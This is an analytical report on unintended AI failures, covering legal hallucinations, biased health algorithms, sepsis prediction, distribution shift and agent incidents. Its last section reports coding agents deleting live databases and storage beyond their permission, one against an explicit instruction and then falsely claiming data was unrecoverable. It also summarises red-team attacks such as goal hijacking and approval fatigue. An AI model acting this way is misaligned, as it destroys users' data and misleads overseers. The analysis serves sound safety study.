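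Robert also reports that the number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes this largely to better models and tools, but some of the decline may only reflect delays in finding cases. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, 944 of its cases date from before 2026. The database held only 712 cases at the end of 2025, so Charlotin would have added about 230 of these older cases later. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

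*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) points out that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. But professionals do this too. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post quoting The Guardian, describes a senior British prosecutor who cited a non-existent case. The newspaper understood that the citation came from an AI response generated during an internet search. Someone in a hurry might mistake such a response for an ordinary search result.

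### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. The review examined the framework for penalising welfare recipients who do not meet their obligations, and the computer system behind it. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review credited a law professor with a book that did not exist. He found about 20 errors, including other non-existent references and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

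The department published a corrected version in October, with a disclosure that Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

Deloitte did not say that AI had caused the errors, but invented references are typical of language models. If AI was the cause, the failure combined confident falsehoods with overreliance, and removing either would have prevented the errors. Looking up each reference in a library catalogue would probably have caught them. Deloitte's failure to check seems more serious than the model's errors, because the department had hired the firm to provide assurance. There is no sign that anyone made a false claim about what GPT-4o could do.

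Hallucinations have turned up in KPMG's work as well as Deloitte's, according to *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, 2026). The problem is also common in science. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 hallucinated citations. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

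### The English-language test

In the British English-test case, people treated the software's results as more certain at each step. The software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Staff at ETS, the testing company, then declared about 60% of the flagged tests invalid and the rest questionable, clearing none. The Home Office started cancelling visas although it lacked the expertise to validate these results and had not yet asked an outside expert about the quality of the voice evidence.

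Hoffmann thinks automation bias and anchoring probably influenced the ETS reviewers. The figures fit that explanation but do not prove it. It is unclear whether the reviewers had been trained to compare voices. They also had good reason to expect some cheating, because a BBC investigation had uncovered it in 2014.

Experts for the two sides later gave error rates from 1% to 30%. If these rates apply to the roughly 33,900 results marked invalid, between 340 and 10,200 of them were marked wrongly. The appeals do not narrow this range much. Raji and colleagues report that 3,600 of the 12,500 people who appealed won, but only a fraction of them won by disproving the accusation.

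The software produced false accusations, and people relied too much on them. More accurate software would have prevented most of the harm. Better checking could also have prevented much of it, for example if reviewers had compared the voices before seeing the software's result, or if someone had stopped the process when they saw the 97% figure. The published accounts do not mention a false claim by the seller about what the software could do. "Suspicious" is a fairly cautious label, but ETS and the Home Office treated it as proof.

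### Do explanations, training or warnings reduce overreliance?

Explanations can make overreliance worse. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Participants relied more on responses that included an explanation, whether the responses were right or wrong. A model can write a fluent explanation for a false answer as easily as for a true one. Participants relied less on wrong responses that came with sources, which readers can check, or that had inconsistent explanations.

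The effort needed to check an AI's suggestions also affects how much people over-rely on them. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's suggestion much easier to check. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance. An organisation could apply this by having its tool show the exact policy clause behind each answer and by giving staff time to read it.

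The evidence on training is less encouraging. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, but for half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The training did not fully protect them, though the experiment could not measure how much it helped because every doctor had received it. Hoffmann also cites research in which people who knew more about AI tended to distrust its recommendations too much, which made their decisions less accurate.

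Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had written rules for using AI and had trained over 200 staff. When the lawyer learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left in the inaccurate account of the cases, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500. He had plainly not checked his argument against the decisions he cited, though his conduct alone is weak evidence of whether the training helped his colleagues.

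Specific warnings seem to help somewhat. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began by expressing doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers themselves, though they still accepted some wrong ones. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

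An insurer that wanted its chatbot to express doubt in this way would first need to calibrate it. Otherwise the chatbot might hedge when it was right about car insurance and sound certain when it was wrong about floods, and staff would check the car insurance answers and miss the errors about floods.

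## How do design, data and changing conditions cause unintended failure?

An unintended failure can begin long before anyone sees a wrong output. The designers may have chosen the wrong thing to predict, or the programmers may have made a mistake that no test caught. A system can also work well for months and then fail because conditions have changed or a supplier has altered the underlying model.

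### Choosing the wrong target

A predictive system usually learns from past cases with recorded outcomes. Its designers have to pick one recorded fact, called the target, to stand for what they care about. If they pick badly, the system can predict the target accurately and still be wrong about what they care about.

American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so many systems use software to rank the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used commercial ranking algorithm. The algorithm predicted each patient's health-care costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

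Sicker patients often cost more, but American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients because access to care is unequal. The algorithm therefore tended to give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick White patient. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

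Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes. One lives near a clinic, and their care costs $8,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments, and their care costs $5,000. An algorithm that predicted both costs exactly would still rank the second patient as less in need.

Accuracy tests can easily miss this problem. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional check would have approved cost as a reliable measure. To find the fault, Obermeyer and colleagues had to compare the scores with how ill the patients were, which the algorithm was not predicting. More cost data would only have made the algorithm better at predicting costs.

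*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that the findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the 46.5% figure may not hold elsewhere. The mechanism probably applies more widely, because Obermeyer and colleagues describe predicting costs as typical of the industry.

This case belongs under design because the fault lay in the decision to use the cost records, which may have been accurate. Some researchers call it "label bias", which makes it sound like a fault in the data.

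Designers also decide what happens when a system makes a mistake. In 2014 Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that people could silence by waving at it. The company had found in testing that the sensor could sometimes switch off by accident. As Raji and colleagues point out, no sensor can recognise a wave with complete accuracy. The product was dangerous because it had no safeguard for when the sensor was wrong.

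### Mistakes in building the system

A sensible plan can still go wrong when people turn it into software. The Arkansas home-care algorithm, for example, used answers to a health questionnaire to calculate each person's hours of care. Hoffmann reports that its errors affected more than 19% of recipients and came to light only through a lawsuit.

These errors were hard for recipients to identify because they could not tell a programming mistake from a deliberate cut. Suppose the written rules add ten hours a week for cerebral palsy, but the program ignores the questionnaire answer about that condition. A tester could find the error by filling in the questionnaire twice, changing only that answer, and seeing that the hours stay the same. A recipient sees only one result, so they cannot make this comparison.

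The agency was in a much better position to check the cuts. Many recipients' health had not changed since the previous year's assessment, so staff could have listed the largest cuts among these people and checked a few dozen by hand. Some of the cuts would probably have turned out to be what the formula's designers wanted. Correcting the code would not restore those hours, and any dispute over them would be about policy.

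Secrecy can delay the discovery of such errors. When people with disabilities in Idaho suddenly lost much of their assistance, the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho asked how the state had calculated the new amounts and learned that the formula was a trade secret. It became public only after a class action and a court order. Idaho had an appeals process, but the reviewers thought they lacked the authority and expertise to question the formula's result.

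Hoffmann recommends that deployers set up complaint procedures in which a person reviews the decision. The Idaho case suggests that this will achieve little unless the reviewer can see the calculation and overrule it.

### Unrepresentative samples and bad labels

A sample is unrepresentative if it differs in some important way from the cases the system will handle. Idaho's formula may have been built on such a sample, because its builders threw out two-thirds of their historical records as faulty. Raji and colleagues blame the way the team built the formula, but repairing it would have to start with the data.

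Throwing out bad records can distort a sample. Suppose the state had 900 records, 300 of them for people with complex needs, whose files are longer and so contain more mistakes. If the builders discarded 270 of those 300 and 330 of the other 600, only 30 of the remaining 300 records would be for people with complex needs. Their share of the sample would have fallen from a third to a tenth, and a formula built on the remaining records might badly underestimate the help they need. Collecting more records and cleaning them the same way would reproduce the distortion.

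Labels, the answers recorded for each case used to train or test a system, can also be bad. In that situation the designers have chosen the right target, but the records of it are wrong or inconsistent.

One example is sepsis, which occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The early symptoms are vague, and researchers usually have to infer from hospital records who had it and when. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. They counted 2,366 cases of sepsis under one definition and 5,832 under another.

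They then tested a sepsis prediction model against each definition, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition, even though the patients and the model's scores were the same each time. A hospital that compares a vendor's AUC with its own therefore needs to know which definition of sepsis was used for each.

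### What can change after deployment

Even a well-built system with good data can fail when conditions change. To describe the changes precisely, let X stand for the inputs that the system sees, such as a patient's age and temperature, and Y for the outcome, such as whether the patient develops sepsis. The joint distribution, P(X, Y), describes how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs. There are two ways to split it:

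P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X) = P(X | Y) × P(Y)

The three standard kinds of distribution shift differ in which part of the data distribution changes. P(Y | X) is the probability of an outcome given the inputs, and P(X | Y) is the probability of the inputs given the outcome.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), the mix of inputs | P(Y \| X) | The hospital admits more elderly patients, but a patient of a given age with given symptoms is as likely to have sepsis as before |
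| Prior shift | P(Y), how common the outcome is | P(X \| Y) | Sepsis becomes rarer, but patients who have it show the same symptoms |
| Concept drift | P(Y \| X), what the inputs mean | Perhaps P(X) | Doctors start ordering blood tests for everyone, so an order is no longer a sign that they suspect sepsis |

Covariate shift does harm only when a model has not learned the right relation for every kind of patient, for example when it has seen few elderly patients and predicts badly for them. Developers can test for this in advance but may choose the wrong tests. Raji and colleagues cite work by Taori and co-authors on image recognition, where developers often test models on artificially distorted photographs. The models still proved fragile to real changes in lighting or the subject's pose.

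Prior shift and concept drift overlap because both change P(Y | X). If sepsis becomes rarer, for example, a fever is less likely to mean sepsis. But in prior shift, that change comes entirely from the change in how common sepsis is, which makes it much easier to correct.

The kinds of drift also differ in how quickly an organisation can notice them. A hospital can see that its patients are getting older as soon as they are admitted. Concept drift may leave the inputs looking the same, so nobody will notice it until someone compares the predictions with the patients' outcomes.

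### The same detector on two wards

Prior shift can make a detector's alerts unreliable even though the detector works exactly as before. Suppose a detector raises an alert for 90% of patients who have a condition (90% sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of patients who do not (90% specificity). A hospital tests it on an intensive care ward where 20% of patients have the condition, then installs it on general wards where 2% do.

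| Per 1,000 patients | 20% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 180 | 18 |
| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 69% | 16% |

The general formula is:

share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

A manager could easily miss the problem because the detector classifies 90% of patients correctly on both kinds of ward, and its AUC does not depend on prevalence. The number of alerts per 1,000 patients also falls from 260 to 116, which might look like an improvement. Only the nurses who answer the alerts would notice that about five in six are now false.

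If the detector displays a probability with each alert, the hospital can correct that figure without retraining the detector. On the intensive care ward, the odds that an alert was right were 180 to 80, or 2.25. The odds of having the condition have since fallen by a factor of 12.25, from 200:800 to 20:980. Dividing 2.25 by 12.25 gives odds of about 0.18, or a probability of 16%. The displayed probability would then be accurate, but the nurses would have just as many false alerts to answer. The correction also fails if the relation between symptoms and disease has changed, as in concept drift.

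Real sepsis alerts follow the same arithmetic. Dutta and colleagues found sepsis in 2.9% of visits under one of the definitions they used. At one setting, the model caught 82.4% of these cases and raised false alerts on 19.3% of the other visits. The formula predicts that about 11% of the alerts would be correct, and the actual figure was 11.4%.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented example of these problems combining is a sepsis alert system made by Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the first version using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals installed the system.

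*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on the records of 27,697 adults admitted to the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of their 38,455 hospital stays (7%). The model calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert.

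The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. It missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%) and raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays. These figures imply that about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Alerts are most useful when doctors have not yet acted, but the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

Epic disputed the findings, replying that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes to define sepsis, which the researcher called "imprecise". Part of the gap between the two results therefore probably came from the difference in labels.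 Some may have come from distribution shift, since Epic's data were several years old and from other hospitals, but the comparison cannot show how much.

Raji and colleagues treat the case as a failure to test the product properly before release. They also say the model "discriminated against under-represented demographics", but they may have misunderstood the phrase "poor discrimination" in the paper by Wong, Otles and colleagues. There it means that the model was bad at telling patients with sepsis from those without it.

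Later work found a design fault that would have caused trouble even if nothing had changed since 2015. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 adults. The model ranked patients with sepsis above other patients 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

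The likely explanation is that the model's predictions reflected the doctors' own suspicions. Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they think a patient may have sepsis, and the model's first version used antibiotics as an input. It could therefore score well by flagging patients whose treatment had already begun, which doesn't help a doctor who wants a warning.

### What later versions achieved

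Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can train on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. When the researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The old version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged at the same sensitivity had sepsis. This is strong evidence of an improvement, because the patients and the definition of sepsis were the same for both versions.

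Hospitals can differ in more ways than the two wards in the example. Sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth in Cleveland than at Michigan (2.2% of encounters compared with 5.9%), which alone would make more of MetroHealth's alerts false. But 20% of its alerts were right, compared with 13% at Michigan. The model raised false alerts for 4% of MetroHealth's patients without sepsis and 17% of Michigan's. Michigan's hospital is a specialist centre with more complex cases, which are probably harder to tell apart from sepsis. When a model moves to a new hospital, several parts of the joint distribution are likely to change together.

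These results exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model cannot make reliable predictions for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. All four sites had tuned the model to their own patients, so the figures may not apply to a hospital that skips this step. The study was not designed to test whether the alerts saved lives.

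The alerts may also have changed the data used to judge them. The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. A false alert could then be counted as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues think this effect was small, because the recorded rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level.

It is less clear whether the second version still relies on doctors' suspicions. At the four sites, its AUC fell only slightly when the researchers counted just the predictions made before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis. Dutta and colleagues, who tested the second version at their own hospitals, found no drop in AUC for predictions made before doctors ordered cultures or antibiotics, using the sepsis definition on which they had trained the model. But the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for predictions made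 before a lactic acid test, which doctors also order when they suspect sepsis.

A model's measured performance also depends on whether researchers score patients or individual predictions. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, many studies score patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues did both. When they checked whether sepsis followed each prediction within 12 hours, the second version's AUC was only 0.75 to 0.85, and between 3% and 5% of its alerts were right. A hospital would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed in that time. These figures are closer to what a nurse experiences, because the nurse has to decide how to respond to each alert without knowing how the patient will score later.

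Other Epic products besides the sepsis model have also done worse when tested outside the company. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined studies of several Epic prediction tools and found lower and more variable performance than Epic had reported.

Hospitals have been slow to change versions. In August 2025, four years after Wong, Otles and colleagues published their findings, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original version and 95 used the second.

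### Changes that a supplier makes

An organisation that uses a model over the internet depends on a supplier who can change the model at any time. If OpenAI adjusted GPT-5 to give shorter answers, the insurance company's chatbot might stop mentioning that a policy excludes flood damage. The model would have changed while the customers, their questions and the policies stayed the same, so this would not be a distribution shift.

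Bajaj calls this an "upstream provider silent update" and classes it as model drift, along with shifts in the input data. The grouping makes sense for the deployer, because in both cases the system's behaviour changes although nobody in the organisation has touched it. But the insurer could respond to a shift in customers' questions by updating its instructions and test cases, whereas after a silent update it first has to find out what the supplier did.

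In Bajaj's example, developers using GPT-4 reported in March 2023 that it had begun to follow instructions and write code differently, although OpenAI had not announced an update. According to Bajaj, the change was discovered through developer forums after about a week, and nobody's monitoring raised an alert. This is fairly weak evidence. OpenAI had only released GPT-4 that month, so developers had little experience to compare it with, and some may have changed their own prompts without realising how much this would matter.

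Bajaj also classified 36 public incidents and found that 53% were silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. This August 2026 figure is more recent, but it covers every kind of failure, including invented legal citations. The sample also includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which most people would not call AI. The figure suggests that organisations often fail to notice when their systems go wrong, but it does not show how often suppliers are to blame. Good evidence on that may be hard to get, because outsiders usually cannot tell that a supplier has changed a model unless the supplier says so.

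Ordinary monitoring is unlikely to detect these changes because it mostly counts crashes and slow responses, and an altered model still responds promptly. Bajaj suggests tracking the length of outputs and how closely they resemble earlier ones. For example, the insurer could ask its chatbot the same 200 questions every morning and have someone read any answers that have changed.

A single accuracy score can miss large changes in a system's outputs. Bajaj cites research by Pandey in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five successive checks, while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

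Even an announced update can cause problems if the deployer leaves everything else unchanged. In the 2021 study of Epic's first sepsis model, a score of 6 counted as an alert. With the second version, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that installed the new version but kept the old threshold could receive far more alerts than it was prepared for.

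### Systems that work as designed and still do harm

Hoffmann's category of integration harm, in which a working system does damage because of its setting, includes a case from policing. In 2016 Chicago's police department introduced ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire and alerts the police. An evaluation of the next six years, published in 2024, found that the system led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before its introduction. Meanwhile, the police sent officers to 911 calls more slowly, the officers arrived later, and they were less likely to arrest the perpetrator.

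The police had more alerts to answer but apparently not enough extra officers to do so. If each dispatch occupied two officers for half an hour, 70 dispatches a day would take 70 officer-hours.

Whether this was a failure of the AI depends partly on how many of the alerts were real. If all of them were, a perfect detector would have delayed the 911 calls just as much. If most were false, a more accurate detector would have sent officers out less often, and this would be an ordinary AI failure. Hoffmann treats the system as functional but gives no error rate. Gunshots are rare compared with fireworks and other loud bangs, which is some reason to suspect that many alerts were false.

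Raji and colleagues argue that people should establish whether a product works before they weigh its benefits and drawbacks. For ShotSpotter, this means first checking whether the alerts are accurate. If they were, Chicago would have to compare the value of reaching shootings sooner with the harm of reaching other emergencies late. Engineers could not settle that by improving the microphones, because it is a decision about how to use police officers.

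Starbucks' scheduling software is a different case, although Hoffmann puts it in the same category. The software cut the company's costs, but its unpredictable schedules made it hard for employees to budget or plan their lives outside work.

As with the health-cost algorithm, the target set by the designers of Starbucks' scheduling software left out something important. But the health systems did not achieve their goal of finding the sickest patients, while Starbucks did save money, as it intended. The software succeeded by the company's own standard at the time, and only the employees who relied on it for a workable schedule would have called it a failure.

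But Starbucks could have reduced the harm by changing the software, for example by adding a rule that fixed every shift two weeks in advance, though this would have made scheduling somewhat less efficient. I would therefore call it a design failure, because the designers considered the company's needs and overlooked those of the staff. Hoffmann comes close to this view, since she attributes the harm to a design that considered people's needs one-sidedly.

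The same could be true of another of Hoffmann's examples. An audit found that Amazon's search engine ranked products spreading vaccine misinformation above products with accurate information. She regards this as a side effect of software meant to promote popular and relevant products. One could equally say that popularity was the wrong target for health information.

Charles Perrow's normal accident theory explains how harm can occur when no single part has broken. Perrow argued in 1984 that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies this theory to AI and therefore recommends studying the properties of the whole system instead of looking for one root cause.

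Chicago's gunfire alerts and 911 calls were coupled in this way because they drew on the same officers. But in Perrow's theory, the people running the system cannot understand the events that lead to the accident. Chicago's problem was much simpler. Before switching the system on, the department could have estimated the workload from the expected number of alerts and the time each would take, then compared this workload with the number of officers on duty.

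## Do AI agents that act on company systems fit the categories?

Most of the systems described so far produce a score, an alert or a piece of text, and a person decides what to do with it. An AI agent takes actions itself through software tools, such as editing files, sending messages, making payments or running commands on a company's servers. Usually a language model picks an action, receives the result and picks the next one, until it reports that the task is finished.

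If the insurance company's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a £500 refund is due, an employee may notice before the company pays it. An agent that can issue refunds would make the payment itself. The damage then depends on whether the insurer can undo the action. It can restore a deleted file if it has a backup, and it may recover a payment, but it cannot undo the disclosure if the agent emails someone's medical history to a stranger.

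Agents also take many steps in a row. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, a 100-step task has a 37% chance of having no errors (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Agents can notice and repair some of their own errors, so their chance of finishing correctly is higher than this for most work, but they cannot repair a step that has destroyed the only copy of something.

Some losses come from an agent taking too many actions, even though no single action is wrong. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 documented incidents in which working agents overran their budgets, got stuck in loops or retried a step without limit.

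The damage an agent can do depends on its permissions. Van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom (2026) interviewed 62 data and technology executives for *Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space*. They describe "autonomy creep", in which an organisation hands over one task after another without reconsidering who oversees the agents. Combining agents' permissions can also create new risks. If one of the insurer's agents may read salary records and another may email suppliers, together they can email salaries to suppliers, which no manager approved.

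### Three incidents at work

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which had permission to change the live database. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without his approval, but it deleted the live data on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data. Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded, so the lasting loss was mostly time. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate customers' development databases from their live ones.

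The deletion and the false statement about restoring the data are different failures. The statement was the kind of confident falsehood a chatbot might produce. If Lemkin had believed it, the temporary data loss could have become permanent.

In December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their costs went down for 13 hours in part of China. The Financial Times reported two months later that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system, and that Kiro had deleted and recreated the environment. Amazon blamed user error, not AI. It said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer this explanation, though it may also be right.

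The third incident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. This erased the live customer data and the backups stored with it. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it also allowed deletions. Railway later recovered the data.

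The agent disobeyed an explicit order from Lemkin. At PocketOS, the more striking fault was that a token had far broader permissions than its owner knew. Still, a careful human engineer would probably have asked before using a token from an unrelated file to delete anything.

### Microsoft's scheme

Several groups have classified failures specifically for agents. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, 2025) lists 27 failure modes. It comes from Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the team catalogued failures from tests of its own agents, then refined the list with colleagues across the company and through interviews with outside practitioners.

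The scheme classifies failure modes by two criteria. The first is whether they affect security or safety. Security failures compromise the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, while safety failures affect responsible use and typically harm users or society. The second is whether they are novel, meaning they occur only in agents, or existing, meaning other AI systems have them but agents make them more likely or more damaging.

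| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel** | 4 modes, such as an agent putting its objective ahead of people's safety | 6 modes, such as one agent impersonating another |
| **Existing** | 7 modes, such as hallucination and misinterpreted instructions | 10 modes, such as incorrect permissions and excessive agency |

Excessive agency means that an agent does more than anyone expected because nobody has limited its actions clearly enough. In an invented example, a manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent, which has full access to the personnel system, dismisses the employee.

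An AI agent that deletes a database when nobody has attacked it could fit several categories in the scheme. Bryan and colleagues describe one agent that is told to "get rid of" a record and deletes the whole table. They class this as misinterpretation, an existing safety failure. Another agent has to keep adding entries to a database that is nearly full, so it deletes all the old ones. They class this as prioritisation, a novel safety failure. If an agent deleted the same table because nobody had limited its powers, that would be excessive agency, an existing security failure. An investigator would need to know why the agent deleted the table to choose between these categories.

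Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories after a year of testing deployed agents. They include hijacking an agent's goal, hiding instructions in images, and planting material early in a session to bias later steps. All seven describe attacks or information that would help an attacker, as one would expect from a team whose job is to attack systems. None would make the incidents at Replit, Amazon or PocketOS easier to classify.

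In testing, the red team most consistently exploited the step at which a person approves an action. It sometimes sent so many requests that people stopped reading them, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. This weakness matters for accidents too, because an employee who has approved 80 harmless commands in a morning is just as likely to approve a mistaken 81st when there is no attacker.

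### Agents that work together

Cemri and co-authors (2025) studied systems in which several language-model agents divide a task between them, for example with one writing code and another reviewing it. They read more than 200 records of such runs, from seven software frameworks, and built their categories from what they found. The result was MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. It has 14 failure modes in three groups, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* gives each group's share of the failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies MAST to other agents, lists most of the modes:

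- **Specification issues (42%)** include disobeying the task's instructions, repeating steps and losing track of the earlier conversation.
- **Inter-agent misalignment (37%)** includes failing to ask for clarification, withholding information and acting in a way that contradicts the stated reasoning.
- **Task verification (21%)** includes stopping too early and checking the result badly or not at all.

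As far as Lemkin's account shows, his agent worked alone, but it clearly disobeyed its instructions, and MAST has a label for that. MAST is less suited to classifying damage done during a task, because Cemri and co-authors counted a run as a failure if the agents did not achieve the task's objectives. By that definition, a run in which the agents finished the task but deleted a client's records along the way would not count as a failure.

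Other schemes for classifying agent failures are narrower. One by Greyling (2026), described in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, sorts failures by which layer of the software around the model an engineer should repair.

### Failures caused by instructions that should have helped

A "skill" is a package of reusable instructions that an agent can load for a certain kind of task, such as building spreadsheets. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) investigated why skills sometimes make agents do worse.

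An agent that fails a task while using a skill might have failed without it, because the task was too hard. Dong and colleagues therefore compared pairs of runs with the same task, model, files and automatic test, which differed only in the skill. They treated a pair as a candidate if the agent failed with one skill but passed with a similar skill or none. After removing duplicates and doubtful cases, they agreed on one root cause for each of the 125 remaining failures.

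| Root cause | Failures | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Task implementation | 86 | The agent got a required element wrong (46), left it out (36), or spent so long on procedure that it did not finish (4) |
| Misplaced files | 24 | The agent produced plausible work but put it in the wrong place |
| Environment | 13 | The agent relied on software or settings that did not work or that the test did not share |
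| Applicability | 2 | The skill did not suit the task |

In one task, the agent had to calculate a country's net exports as a percentage of GDP. With the skill loaded, it didn't multiply by 100, so every value was 100 times too small. In another, it installed a newer version of a software library and checked its work against it, but the test used the older version in the project's files.

Dong and colleagues had filtered out skills whose descriptions did not resemble those of the original ones, and the agent could decline to load a skill that looked irrelevant. Both steps would have removed many unsuitable skills before they could cause a failure, so the low share in the last row does not show that agents rarely use a skill outside its proper scope. The share could be much higher in a company where staff download skills from public sites and require agents to use them.

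The paired runs are good evidence about causes, and usually better than a news report. But a model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next by chance, so the comparison can still be misleading. The runs were also benchmark exercises, so nobody lost any data or money, and they used only one model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Dong and colleagues found another 182 cases in which the agent passed the test but the skill more than doubled either the time taken or the amount of text processed. The most common cause, in 67 cases, was excessive checking. An organisation that tells its agents to verify everything will avoid some errors, but the agents may take twice as long or process twice as much text on work that was already right.

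### When no person meant the harm

Neither Lemkin nor Replit wanted his data deleted, so by the definitions used here this was an unintended failure. The agent went beyond what Lemkin had allowed, but this was not out-of-scope use, because Lemkin was using a coding agent to write code, as the provider intended.

"Unintended" is arguably an odd word for the deletion of the database, because the agent issued commands to change or remove data while pursuing a task, and those commands worked exactly as written. The MIT causal scheme seems able to cover this case, because its categories include an AI system as the cause of a harm and "intentional" as the type of intent.

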